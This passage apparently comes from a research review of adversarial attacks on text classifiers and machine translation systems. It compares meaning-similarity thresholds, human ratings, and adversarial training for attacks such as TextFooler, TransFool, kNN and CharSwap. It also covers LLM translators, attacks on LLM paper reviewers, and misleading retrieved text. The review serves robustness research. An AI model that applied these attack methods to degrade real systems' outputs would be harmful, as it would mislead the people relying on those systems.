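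Attack success rates fall to about 10 per cent well before the word-similarity threshold reaches 0.9. Hauser and colleagues object that the stricter thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 discard lower-scoring substitutions that their raters accepted. They did find that people were more likely to accept a substitution when its word or sentence similarity was higher. But the relationship is probabilistic, so lowering the threshold to keep more good substitutions also lets in more bad ones.

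### Labels that survive when the meaning does not

Most earlier human evaluations of attacks were small. Jin and colleagues' evaluation of TextFooler, for example, used two raters. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were English film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants chose a label, guessed whether a computer had altered the text, and rated how well the altered version preserved the original's meaning, from 1 ("No") through 2 ("Somehow") and 3 ("Almost") to 4 ("Yes").

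| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of GeneticAttack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People labelled the texts TextFooler altered almost as accurately as the originals, but rated their meaning about halfway between "Somehow" and "Almost" preserved. Many of these texts are therefore fair tests of a sentiment classifier, but would not be fair tests of a translation system scored against the original reference translation.

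The faster GeneticAttack scores higher than TextFooler in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, whereas Morris and colleagues' raters preferred TextFooler to the original GeneticAttack. Dyrmishi and colleagues' comparison isn't quite fair to TextFooler. They deliberately showed texts with a wide range of changes, up to 40 per cent of the words for most attacks, but the faster GeneticAttack never changes more than 20 per cent, and they found that larger changes preserved less meaning.

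LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's output, but their survey suggests that people might. Participants reported newly added errors in 40.6 per cent of the survey's altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 per cent.

### Human checks in a shared task

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (2024), by Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, reports on a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The automatic score was the product of three numbers: 1 if the label changed or 0 if it didn't, similarity in meaning as measured by BLEURT-20, and similarity in spelling. The organisers then had people judge 100 successful examples from each team, all from a fact-checking task. Changing a name, place or year counted as changing the meaning, so this standard is closer to what a translation test needs than one based on sentiment.

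The automatic and human rankings differed sharply. An attack that replaced letters with lookalikes came last on the automatic score, but people ranked it high on preserving meaning. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), by Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, showed the opposite pattern. It succeeded over 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all of its human-rated examples came from attacks on a fact-checking classifier, where its average BLEURT-20 similarity was 0.84. People judged that 7 per cent of the rated examples preserved the meaning, 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent made no sense.

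Fazla and colleagues attribute much of this to their masked language model, which can produce antonyms, and to the option of deleting words. Other teams did much better. In the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 318 of 680 labels (47 per cent) mark the meaning as preserved, although the overview describes only 600 pairs.

### Similarity thresholds in newer attacks

Some recent studies still rely on high similarity scores alone. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack on language models that review scientific papers. It reports BERTScores above 0.98 and concludes that the attacks largely preserve meaning. Those scores are weak support for the conclusion, because TextFooler fared poorly with human raters and BERTScore varies little between good and bad attacks on translation.

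Other studies treat the threshold as a setting to tune. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a language model to rate similarity from 1 to 10 and describes the minimum rating as a trade-off between attack success and closeness to the original. A looser threshold doesn't always help the attacker. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested attacks that lower the confidence language models state in their answers. On a set of medical questions, lowering the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.4 made little difference in most cases. The study chose this dataset because the attacks had worked least well on it, so the similarity filter may not have been what limited them.

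The closest recent parallel to TFAdjusted is *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which alters questions to make small language models give answers that contradict the text they were given. The attack uses a cosine similarity threshold during the search, then applies a stricter test that requires the original and altered questions to entail each other. At a threshold of 0.75, every attack appeared to succeed, but the final test rejected 93 per cent of the examples, leaving a success rate of 6.7 per cent. At 0.80, it rejected 86 per cent, leaving a success rate of 14.3 per cent.

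The best threshold gave final success rates of 20.0 per cent for one model and 16.7 per cent for the other. The samples were probably small, judging by rates like one in fifteen and one in seven, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, a stricter filter during the search can evidently produce more valid examples, because the attack no longer stops at candidates that the final test would reject. TFAdjusted had no separate final test, so stricter filters could only lower its measured success rate.

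## The trade-off between similarity and damage in attacks on translation

A tighter constraint may reduce the damage an attack does to a translation without stopping the attack, because a translation can get slightly or much worse. An attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails, and stricter filters cut TextFooler's success rate against classifiers from over 80 per cent to under 15. Researchers have tightened constraints on translation attacks by limiting the permitted edits, raising the weight of a similarity penalty and filtering finished examples, but apparently not yet by using a threshold set by human raters.

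### Limiting the permitted edits

Michel and colleagues compared their Unconstrained, kNN and CharSwap attacks on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. For each language, they trained LSTMs and Transformers on IWSLT2016, a collection of translated talks. One version of each model takes whole words as input and the other takes word fragments. Every attack made three substitutions per sentence. The results for the French LSTM that takes whole words were as follows.

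| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in target chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| kNN | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| CharSwap | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

A relative decrease of 25.6 means that the translations lost about a quarter of their score, which fell from 57.5 to roughly 43. The sum is Michel and colleagues' success measure S, which ranges from 0 to 200. A sum above 100 means that the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

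CharSwap's sum exceeds 100 for all 12 combinations of language and system, ranging from 102.8 to 110.2. The sum for the kNN attack never reaches 100, and the sum for Unconstrained exceeds 100 once, by half a point.

How much damage an attack loses under a constraint evidently depends on the type of constraint. Compared with Unconstrained, kNN preserves 3.3 more points of source similarity but does 10.4 points less damage. CharSwap preserves 12.3 more points and does only 2.0 points less damage. CharSwap does well because a misspelled word is missing from a word-level system's vocabulary, while chrF compares characters, and only a few of those change. Of the seven pairs of neighbouring letters in "Pourquoi", four remain in "Puorquoi" and none in kNN's replacement, "interrogez".

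This is also why chrF may be biased towards CharSwap. "Movie" is a good synonym for "film" but shares no pair of letters with it, so it would score lower on chrF than most typos. Michel and colleagues considered this objection and found that kNN's sentences scored higher than CharSwap's on METEOR for similarity to the originals in Czech and German, but not in French. METEOR may have the opposite bias, since it handles misspellings poorly.

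They reply that chrF agrees with human ratings better than METEOR, even on kNN's sentences. The difference on those sentences is small (a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.58), and the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A metric could rank the sentences within each attack correctly and still score every CharSwap sentence ten points too high. The average human rating for each attack would help settle this, but the paper reports only correlations.

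The possible bias matters most for Transformers that read word fragments, the design closest to current systems.

| Source language | kNN: source | kNN: damage | CharSwap: source | CharSwap: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 73.1 | 19.0 | 85.8 | 17.0 |
| German | 75.9 | 18.6 | 87.1 | 18.4 |
| French | 76.5 | 18.6 | 88.0 | 17.9 |

CharSwap does slightly less damage than kNN in all three languages, so its higher sums come entirely from source chrF.

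The balance also depends on the system under attack. The kNN attack did more damage to the Transformer than to the LSTM in every comparison, and Michel and colleagues conclude that Transformers seem less robust to small changes in the embeddings. Part of the gap may come from the edits themselves, because each system has its own embedding space and so its own nearest neighbours. With Czech whole words, kNN did more damage to the Transformer (20.7 compared with 15.0) but also changed the source more (a chrF of 74.9 compared with 78.1). Differences in the edits can't explain the whole gap, because with French whole words the source similarity was almost the same for both systems and the damage was still greater for the Transformer (18.6 compared with 15.2).

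### Raising the weight on similarity

TransFool and the relaxed attack, which learns a probability distribution over tokens, don't limit the permitted words. They use a weight, α, to determine how much a loss of similarity counts against the attack. The relaxed attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{Adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Sim}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Sim} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\frac{v_i \cdot v_i'}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_i'\|}$$

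where v_i and v′_i are the language model's vectors for the old and new tokens in context, and w_i is larger for rare tokens.

If an attack replaces a token of weight 0.05 with one whose cosine similarity to it is 0.6, and the other vectors stay the same, the similarity term rises by 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02. This adds 0.02α to the objective. If the damage term is an average over the tokens of the reference translation, the swap lowers the objective only when it reduces their typical probability enough to outweigh this increase.

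| α | Cost of the swap | Typical probability must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% of its old value |
| 45 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 120 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 300 | 6.0 | 0.2% |

Even at the highest weight, the penalty sets no minimum similarity.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues varied α from 5 to 300 in attacks on Marian English–French, using 200 sentences. As α increased, the altered sentences became more similar to the originals, the damage fell and fewer attacks succeeded. A larger α has the same effects in TransFool. Both papers plot the effects without giving the value at each point, but the axes for the relaxed attack show approximate ranges of 0.3 to 0.9 for similarity and 0.5 to 0.9 for the relative decrease in BLEU. Even the heaviest penalty therefore seems to have left an average decrease of around half or more. One likely reason is that the attack draws 100 sentences from its distributions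 and keeps the most damaging one.

The success rate also depends on how much damage counts as success. At α = 45, the setting for Marian, over 90 per cent of the examples lost more than 30 per cent of their BLEU score. In the main test on 1,000 sentences, 71.8 per cent lost more than half.

A value of α that works for one system may not suit another. For mBART50, Sadrizadeh and colleagues raised α to 120, which gave a success rate of 65.2 per cent and a similarity of 0.87 for French. Even with the same system and α, the results vary with the type of text. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested 300 sentences from each of four English–French collections, success was higher in the collections where similarity was lower.

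| Collection | Similarity | Success |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations documents | 0.87 | 61.9% |
| News commentary | 0.86 | 62.3% |
| European Parliament debates | 0.85 | 64.2% |
| Books | 0.79 | 70.0% |

The differences among the first three are small enough to be due to chance, but the books differ more. The language model represents book passages less well, which makes the penalty less effective, much as a lower α would. A higher success rate on books therefore doesn't show that Marian translates them less robustly.

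Changing α trades similarity against damage within one attack, but a better attack can improve both. The next table compares three attacks on the Marian English–French model, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to measure similarity. Each of the last two columns gives the sum of similarity and damage, following Michel and colleagues' formula.

| Attack | Similarity | BLEU decrease | chrF decrease | Sum with BLEU | Sum with chrF |
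|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed attack | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| kNN | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Seq2Sick | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The relaxed attack preserves more similarity than the other two and does more damage, so a looser penalty can't explain its lead. kNN harms the translation more than the source when measured with BLEU, where its sum is above 1, but not with chrF, where the sum is just below 1. USE also gives fairly high scores to badly altered sentences, so a sum above 1 is easier to reach here than in Michel and colleagues' tests.

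### Filtering finished examples

In an appendix to the TransFool paper, Sadrizadeh and colleagues applied stricter filters to the output of TransFool, kNN and Seq2Sick. One filter set a minimum similarity, measured with the tuned BERT encoder that Morris and colleagues used, and the other used LanguageTool to limit added grammatical errors. Success rates fell as either filter became stricter, but TransFool's remained the highest of the three.

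Filtering finished examples can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged, and a stricter threshold removes at least as many successes as a looser one. The ranking is more informative because it shows that TransFool's lead doesn't depend on examples that these filters would reject, though the filters may miss many changes in meaning.

The attacks would probably have lost fewer successes if the filters had run during the search. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70 of 100 sentences and a filter then rejects the altered versions of 40 of those 70, leaving a success rate of 30 per cent. If the filter had run during the search, the attack could have kept searching on those 40 sentences and might have found acceptable versions for 15 of them, raising the rate to 45 per cent.

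TransFool could search for much longer than it usually does, since it translates only 27 candidates on average but can run for up to 500 rounds. Its success rate after filtering is therefore probably lower than it could be with the constraints built into the search. The ranking of attacks could also change, because an attack with more alternatives left to try would gain more from continuing.

For the same reason, TransFool's curves aren't comparable with the results for TFAdjusted, which applied its filters at every step. Morris and colleagues also chose TFAdjusted's sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 for use with a word filter, so a TransFool sentence that scores 0.98 without one may preserve less of the meaning than a TFAdjusted sentence with the same score.

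### Human ratings of TransFool's sentences

Sadrizadeh and colleagues' human surveys covered 90 sentences, with two raters per survey. TransFool averaged 67.8 out of 100 for similarity in meaning and 66.4 for fluency, higher than kNN and Seq2Sick on both measures.

The instructions defined such a score as roughly equivalent in meaning, though some details may differ. This is close to a 3 on Michel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5. Gradient search and Zou and colleagues' learned attacker also fell short of a 4 on that scale, which requires essentially the same meaning, so TransFool's score isn't unusual.

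Different details are a serious problem for a translation test. If a fax number is changed, for example, a correct translation no longer matches the old reference. An average of 67.8 is reasonable evidence that the altered sentences stay close to the originals, but it doesn't show that the reference translations remain valid. The average could also hide large differences between sentences. If half scored 95 and half scored 40, the average would be 67.5, but only the first half would be suitable for the test.

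The small number of raters adds to the uncertainty, because one lenient rater could raise the average by several points. Raters in the survey of translation quality also agreed only moderately about the reference translations (a correlation of 0.40).

Excluding sentences on which the raters differed by 30 points or more may also have removed the most relevant cases. If an attack changes one name in a long sentence, one rater may give 90 because the two texts are nearly identical, while another gives 40 because the statement is now false, and the sentence would be excluded. The exclusions could have raised or lowered the average, but they make the ratings look more consistent than the full set was.

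### Thresholds in other attacks on translation

Morris and colleagues argue that human evaluation is needed to find the similarity score at which people generally agree that meaning is preserved. No published attack on a translation system seems to have set its thresholds this way, although a less prominent study may have.

Michel and colleagues came closest to a threshold when they found that 90 per cent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF score above 78. They used this number to interpret their results and did not build it into an attack. It would also be a doubtful threshold for comparing attacks, because chrF may favour misspellings like those CharSwap produces. CharSwap's French averages of 87 to 88 are well above the threshold, while kNN's averages of 77 to 78 are close to it.

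Other studies do not use human ratings to set thresholds. Xue and colleagues define a valid adversarial text by a minimum similarity to the source, which they say researchers usually measure with BLEU, and a minimum fall in translation quality. They surveyed 105 people to test the finished examples. Wu and colleagues also had people rate finished examples, using 100 sentences on which every attack had succeeded. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but the sentences may be unusually easy to attack.

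*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) relies on automatic metrics to test attacks on translation services from Baidu, Alibaba and Google. It reports relative decreases of up to 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF, more damage than TransFool did in the same comparison, and a similarity of up to 0.881. These are the best values for each metric and may come from different tests, so one attack may not have achieved all three.

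*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a language model to set its similarity thresholds. The attacks try to make a speech translator produce a chosen message, so the threshold applies to the output and not to the source. For each message, ChatGPT-4 wrote six paraphrases, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you". The lowest similarity between the message and any of the six became the threshold. This method adjusts the threshold to each message, but a single odd paraphrase can lower it considerably. Because the method uses only paraphrases, it also doesn't show how many wrong outputs would pass. Estimating that would require scores for sentences that resemble the message but have a different meaning.

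The attack by Zogaj and colleagues, which trains a language model to rewrite English texts, includes a similarity threshold in its training reward. A rewrite scores +0.5 if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with the original's, and −0.5 otherwise. This score has a weight of 0.8, so failing the test lowers the reward by 0.8 compared with passing. The reward for difficulty is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, up to a maximum of 2. A further fall of 0.16 in estimated quality therefore offsets failing the similarity test. For comparison, the average fall on the WMT25 test set was 0.15.

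Zogaj and colleagues chose the similarity threshold of 0.70 from preliminary experiments, not from human ratings, and they say that preserving the original meaning was not an explicit goal. They first tried a reward that kept rising as the similarity approached 1, but with that reward the model made only minimal edits and its training collapsed earlier.

The looser rule can allow a rewrite that changes the meaning. In one published example, the original describes a celebrity's "valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people", and the rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", so she is mixing with ordinary people instead of selling them luxury. The estimated quality of one system's translation fell from 0.69 for the original to 0.53 for the rewrite.

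Such a change would invalidate a test that used the old reference translation, but Zogaj and colleagues avoid this problem in their human evaluation. Ten native German speakers rated how accurately each German translation reflected the English sentence the system had received. The average rating fell from 56.5 out of 100 for the original texts to 41.3 for the rewrites, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and its grammaticality from 69.8 to 67.1. Among the rewrites, translation quality had no significant correlation with either naturalness or grammaticality, so poor English alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The lower ratings show that the rewrites are harder to translate, but the raters did not judge whether they kept the original meaning, so some of the added difficulty may come from new content rather than new wording.

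## Training on adversarial examples with and without constraints

Researchers also train translation systems on adversarial examples, hoping the systems will handle similar inputs better. Changing a source sentence's meaning can do more harm in training than in a test, because the system learns from a translation that no longer matches the source.

The usual method, adversarial training, combines two losses for each sentence pair. Michel and colleagues write the combined loss as

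$$\mathcal{L}'(x, y) = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{NLL}(x', y)$$

The negative log likelihood (NLL) is the ordinary training loss. When α is 0.5, the original and altered sentences count equally, and when α is 1, the system trains only on altered sentences.

Both terms use the same reference, y. If x′ means the same as x, the system learns from the second term to translate correctly despite the change. Otherwise, it learns a wrong translation. For example, if "win" becomes "lost" but the Chinese reference stays the same, training pushes the system to translate "lost" as "won", the mistake that a user reported to Google.

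### Misspelled words and unrelated words

Michel and colleagues trained word-level LSTMs on 114,000 to 220,000 sentence pairs per language. At each training step, they changed three words per sentence, either without constraints or with CharSwap, which only misspells words. They made the three best-scoring changes at once instead of searching again after each one, so training took less than twice as long as normal.

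In the following results, "clean" is the chrF score on unaltered test sentences, and "damage" is the percentage of its chrF score that the system loses under a CharSwap attack.

| Training | Czech: clean | Czech: damage | German: clean | German: damage | French: clean | French: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.21 | 24.1 | 49.30 | 24.9 | 55.67 | 23.6 |
| Unconstrained, α = 1 | 41.38 | 26.0 | 46.15 | 26.2 | 53.39 | 25.7 |
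| CharSwap, α = 1 | 43.74 | 16.5 | 48.85 | 17.2 | 55.60 | 15.7 |
| Unconstrained, α = 0.5 | 43.68 | 26.5 | 48.60 | 27.3 | 55.55 | 24.9 |
| CharSwap, α = 0.5 | 44.57 | 20.4 | 49.14 | 20.2 | 55.88 | 16.1 |

Training only on altered sentences lowered scores on clean text by 2 to 3 points when the changes were unconstrained, but by at most half a point with CharSwap. Michel and colleagues attribute the larger loss to training pairs in which the reference no longer translates the source. Mixing in the original sentences removed most of that loss, but training on unconstrained changes still gave no protection against CharSwap.

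Another explanation is possible. To these systems every misspelling is an unknown token, so CharSwap training teaches them to fill a gap from the context. Unconstrained training teaches them to translate a real but unrelated word as if it were the original. The experiment therefore shows that misleading words are worse training material than missing ones, which isn't quite the same as showing that human-readable meaning matters. Training on kNN substitutions would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include it.

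The defence was also tested only against the attack used in training. A system that has learned to handle unknown tokens may be just as vulnerable as before to an attack that replaces "pourquoi" with "interrogez".

### Mistakes in the system's own output

Cheng and colleagues trained on real-word substitutions and reported better translations even of clean text. Their method, AdvGen, alters a second input as well as the source, and it doesn't check whether its replacements preserve the meaning.

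In ordinary training, the system always sees the correct preceding words, but when it translates a new sentence it has only its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues imitate this by replacing some of the preceding reference words, z, with plausible alternatives, z′. The words to be predicted stay the same, so the new loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x', z')$$

The training objective adds this loss to the ordinary loss on the original pair and the losses of two language models. The altered positions in z tend to be those the system's attention links to changed source words.

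The training data were 1.2 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and 4.5 million English–German pairs, and the baseline was a standard Transformer. BLEU rose by an average of 2.25 points across six Chinese–English datasets, one of which was used for tuning. For English–German, BLEU rose from 27.30 to 28.34 with a smaller model and from 28.40 to 30.01 with a larger one.

On the tuning set, Cheng and colleagues also measured what each part contributed. All rows except the first include the language-model losses.

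| What training alters | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.59 |
| Nothing, with language-model losses | 45.08 |
| Source only | 45.23 |
| Preceding target words only | 46.26 |
| Both | 46.95 |

Altering only the source adds 0.15 points, while altering only the preceding target words adds 1.18. In the second case, the source x and target y still match, and the system learns to return to the correct translation after a wrong word. The larger gain therefore comes from the part of the method that doesn't depend on preserving the source's meaning.

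Changing too many source words lowered BLEU. With half the preceding target words altered, changing a quarter of the source words raised BLEU from 46.26 to 46.95, but changing half of them lowered it to 45.39. With more substitutions, more reference translations probably no longer match the source, though the substitutions also remove information the system needs.

When Cheng and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the source words with similar ones, the baseline scored 35.71 BLEU and their system 39.89. Their system's lead was 4.2 points, up from 2.4 on clean text, so it was more stable as well as better overall. They also compared each system's output on noisy text with its own output on clean text, and theirs changed less (60.70 BLEU compared with 52.50). This is a risky measure of robustness, because a system that still outputs "won" after the source word has changed to "lost" would score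 perfectly.

### Changing the reference to match

Lai and colleagues allow the meaning of the source to change and alter the reference to match. They align phrases between the source and the reference, and a masked language model replaces a phrase in the source. A second, bilingual model then fills in the corresponding phrase in the reference. In one pair, the Chinese word for "support" became the word for "oppose", and the English changed accordingly. The method replaces about a fifth of the phrases, keeps the pairs that pass the doubly round-trip test, and adds them to the original training data.

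The Transformers were trained on 1.25 million Chinese–English pairs, 5.85 million English–German pairs and about 2 million English–French pairs. The French test uses real text with typos, grammatical errors and switches between languages. All scores are BLEU.

| Added training pairs | Chinese–English, clean | English–German, clean | English–French, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.72 | 27.94 | 35.02 |
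| CharSwap | 42.53 | 27.54 | 35.59 |
| Random phrases, both sides changed | 43.12 | 27.98 | 35.64 |
| Single round-trip test | 43.06 | 27.42 | 35.73 |
| Doubly round-trip test | 43.48 | 28.37 | 36.36 |

The French result is better evidence of robustness than Michel and colleagues' test because its errors came from people rather than from the attack used in training. The full method gained 1.34 points and random replacement gained 0.62, so nearly half of the improvement may come from having more varied data.

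CharSwap slightly lowered the clean scores here. These systems read word fragments, so CharSwap's near-harmless effect on whole-word systems may not carry over.

On Chinese–English text with five kinds of artificial noise, the full method gained 0.7 to 1.9 points on average. The English–German results ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 0.7. English–German gains were larger on round-trip scores, at 1.3 to 3.2 points, but Lai and colleagues also used these scores to select the training pairs, which favours their method on that measure.

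The doubly round-trip test does not check whether the new reference is correct. In the paper's example, the system had reasonably translated a Chinese idiom as "more practical", but the new reference, with a typing error corrected, is "this approach is deriving truth from fact". Training on that pair would teach the system to replace good English with a clumsy literal translation.

### Stricter filters in classifier training

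Nobody seems to have trained a translation system on examples filtered as strictly as TFAdjusted's, but Morris and colleagues did this for a classifier. They attacked all 9,595 film reviews in a training set with TextFooler, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and with TFAdjusted, which produced 825. They added each set of examples to a copy of the original data and fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs (passes through the data), repeating this with five random seeds.

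Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on clean reviews, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Morris and colleagues then ran both attacks against the new models and found that neither set of examples had significantly changed robustness.

The difference in accuracy could come from the quality of the examples or from their number, since the TextFooler set was nine times as large as the other. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have been a useful control. Changes in meaning should also do less harm here than in translation, because the sentiment label often stays correct.

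Morris and colleagues found no gain in robustness, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped. Morris and colleagues also found that results varied widely between random seeds and between epochs, and suggest that the earlier result could have come from a single lucky run. Their own method may also have been too weak, because they generated the examples once, against the original model, while the later attacks targeted the retrained one. Michel and colleagues, by contrast, generated new examples at every training step.

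### Cheap examples that break the rules

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on invalid examples that are quick to generate can protect a model against realistic attacks. For text, they generated these examples with DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as in "pKorly executed comedy". It took 0.15 seconds per example, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on clean text and four on adversarial examples, with new examples in each epoch. The figures below show the percentage of adversarial examples that the model classified correctly.

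| Training examples | Film reviews: TextFooler | Film reviews: PWWS | Tweets: TextFooler | Tweets: PWWS | News: TextFooler | News: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 5.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 9.3 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| TextFooler | 17.7 | 27.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings gave partial protection, and training on TextFooler's examples gave more. Training on DeepWordBug still gave less protection than TextFooler, even with 20 epochs and about four times as many examples. The gain from TextFooler on the same film reviews that Morris and colleagues used suggests that generating fresh examples may matter, though the models also differ.

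These results are weak evidence about preserving meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler and PWWS as realistic, although many of the replacements these attacks make change the meaning. Their own check mainly tests spelling, because it used LanguageTool to correct spelling errors. This eliminated 87 per cent of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7 per cent of TextFooler's. A simpler reading is that training on word replacements protects against other word replacements better than training on typos does.

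The other two domains gave opposite results. In detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), none of the examples that took little computation to generate satisfied the rules of real network traffic, yet training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100 per cent on all three datasets. In malware detection, training on such examples left accuracy at about 76 per cent, even when they met some of the known constraints. Training on the realistic attack raised it to 95 per cent.

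Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing how the attacks move an example in the model's feature space. The low-compute and realistic botnet attacks moved examples in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.39 for malware. But direction alone doesn't predict protection. The text attacks had similarities of about 0.9, yet training on adversarial examples gave only partial protection, perhaps because TextFooler's examples were more widely spread.

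Translation training can tolerate ungrammatical or improbable sentences more easily than changed facts, provided that the reference translation still fits. Similarly, a detector can learn from an impossible record of botnet traffic if the label is still correct. Replacing "win" with "lost" can leave a sentence fluent and realistic, but the original reference is then a wrong translation of it. Realism matters more for making the training examples resemble the errors or attacks that the system will later face.

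### Recent work on noisy speech, manuscripts and retrieved text

The original reference translation can still be correct when an altered word has a different meaning, if the alteration is a speaker's mistake. If a non-native speaker says "happy" but means "happiness", the right translation is the one for "happiness". In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained speech translation systems to handle this kind of error. Their attack searches for the changes to noun, verb and adjective forms that most damage the translation. Producing altered recordings takes a lot of resources, so they first trained the system to represent spoken and written words in similar ways, then inserted the text embeddings of altered words into otherwise clean speech.

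Across four language pairs, the method improved BLEU on altered speech by more than 3 points on average. It performed about as well as training on synthetic altered speech and did better on clean recordings. The test again used the same type of attack as the training.

*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) used random damage instead of an attack. It deleted, swapped or replaced roughly one character in seven in the affected verses to imitate damaged manuscripts and scanning errors, and left the French unchanged. Models trained with more noise did better on noisy text, and corrupting half the training verses was a good general compromise. The French is still the right translation because a damaged manuscript still records the original verse, although heavy damage may leave too little to recover it.

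*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) applies a similar idea to a large language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which translates with the help of retrieved texts. One of its training mixtures contains two examples with misleading retrieved text for every one without any. The source sentence is unchanged, so the reference translation is correct even when the retrieved text is wrong.

None of these three studies compares training with and without a constraint on meaning. Rewrites like those of Zogaj and colleagues could provide difficult training material for current systems, but they intend theirs for harder test sets. Training on the rewrites would require new reference translations, and keeping them varied would also be a problem. Late in its training, their rewriting model collapsed into repeating a few phrases, with "high high" appearing 1,965 times in its output, so they chose an earlier version.

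## Attacks on translation by large language models

Much translation now comes from large language models, which are trained on general text and translate when prompted with an instruction and the source text. In the tests used for the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers first gave each language model a whole document to translate. If the output had the wrong number of paragraphs or was too long, they had the model translate the document again one paragraph at a time.

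Large language models are trained on a wide range of text that probably includes many misspellings and informal phrases, so they may be able to repair a sentence that an attacker has damaged. The prompt also affects the translation, so a robustness figure applies to the model and prompt together. The WMT25 organisers warn that their generic prompt may put systems tuned to a particular instruction at a disadvantage.

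Commercial models don't provide gradients, so an attacker has to query the model or transfer an attack from an open one.

The output can also vary between runs, because a language model often picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model translates a sentence badly in 10 per cent of runs, whatever the wording. An attack that tests 27 harmless variants once each, about as many as TransFool tries, would find at least one apparent success 94 per cent of the time. The attacker needs to translate both the original and the altered sentence several times to rule out such chance successes.

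Comparing the runs is also difficult. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which discusses about 560,000 automatic tests of language models, notes that two outputs can differ and both be acceptable. Testers then need a similarity score to decide whether the outputs agree, and errors in that score cause errors in the test results.

### Robustness to random typos

The systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested in 2017 failed badly on misspelled text. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) ran a similar test on four newer types of system. OPUS models are small Transformers, each trained on one language pair. NLLB is a dedicated translation model for 202 languages, and they tested the 3.3-billion-parameter version. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose commercial model.

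Peters and Martins put typos into 10 to 100 per cent of the words in a standard test set. They made each typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They scored the translations with COMET, giving it the clean source and the reference, and fitted a line to the loss in score against the share of words with typos. The slope estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word had a typo. With a slope of −71, a system loses about 7 points when one word in ten has a typo.

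The results for English–French were as follows.

| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Doubling | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The systems were nearly equal on clean text, but swapped letters reduced OPUS's translation quality about 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's advantage was much smaller for Korean–English, where its slope for swaps was −20.9, compared with −22.9 for NLLB.

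Prompting can't be the whole explanation, because NLLB, a dedicated translation model, did about as well as Tower. Size and the number of languages don't explain the results either. M2M, another multilingual translation model, has 1.2 billion parameters and degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion did almost as well as the larger version. None of the open models used training methods designed for robustness, and Peters and Martins don't identify the cause.

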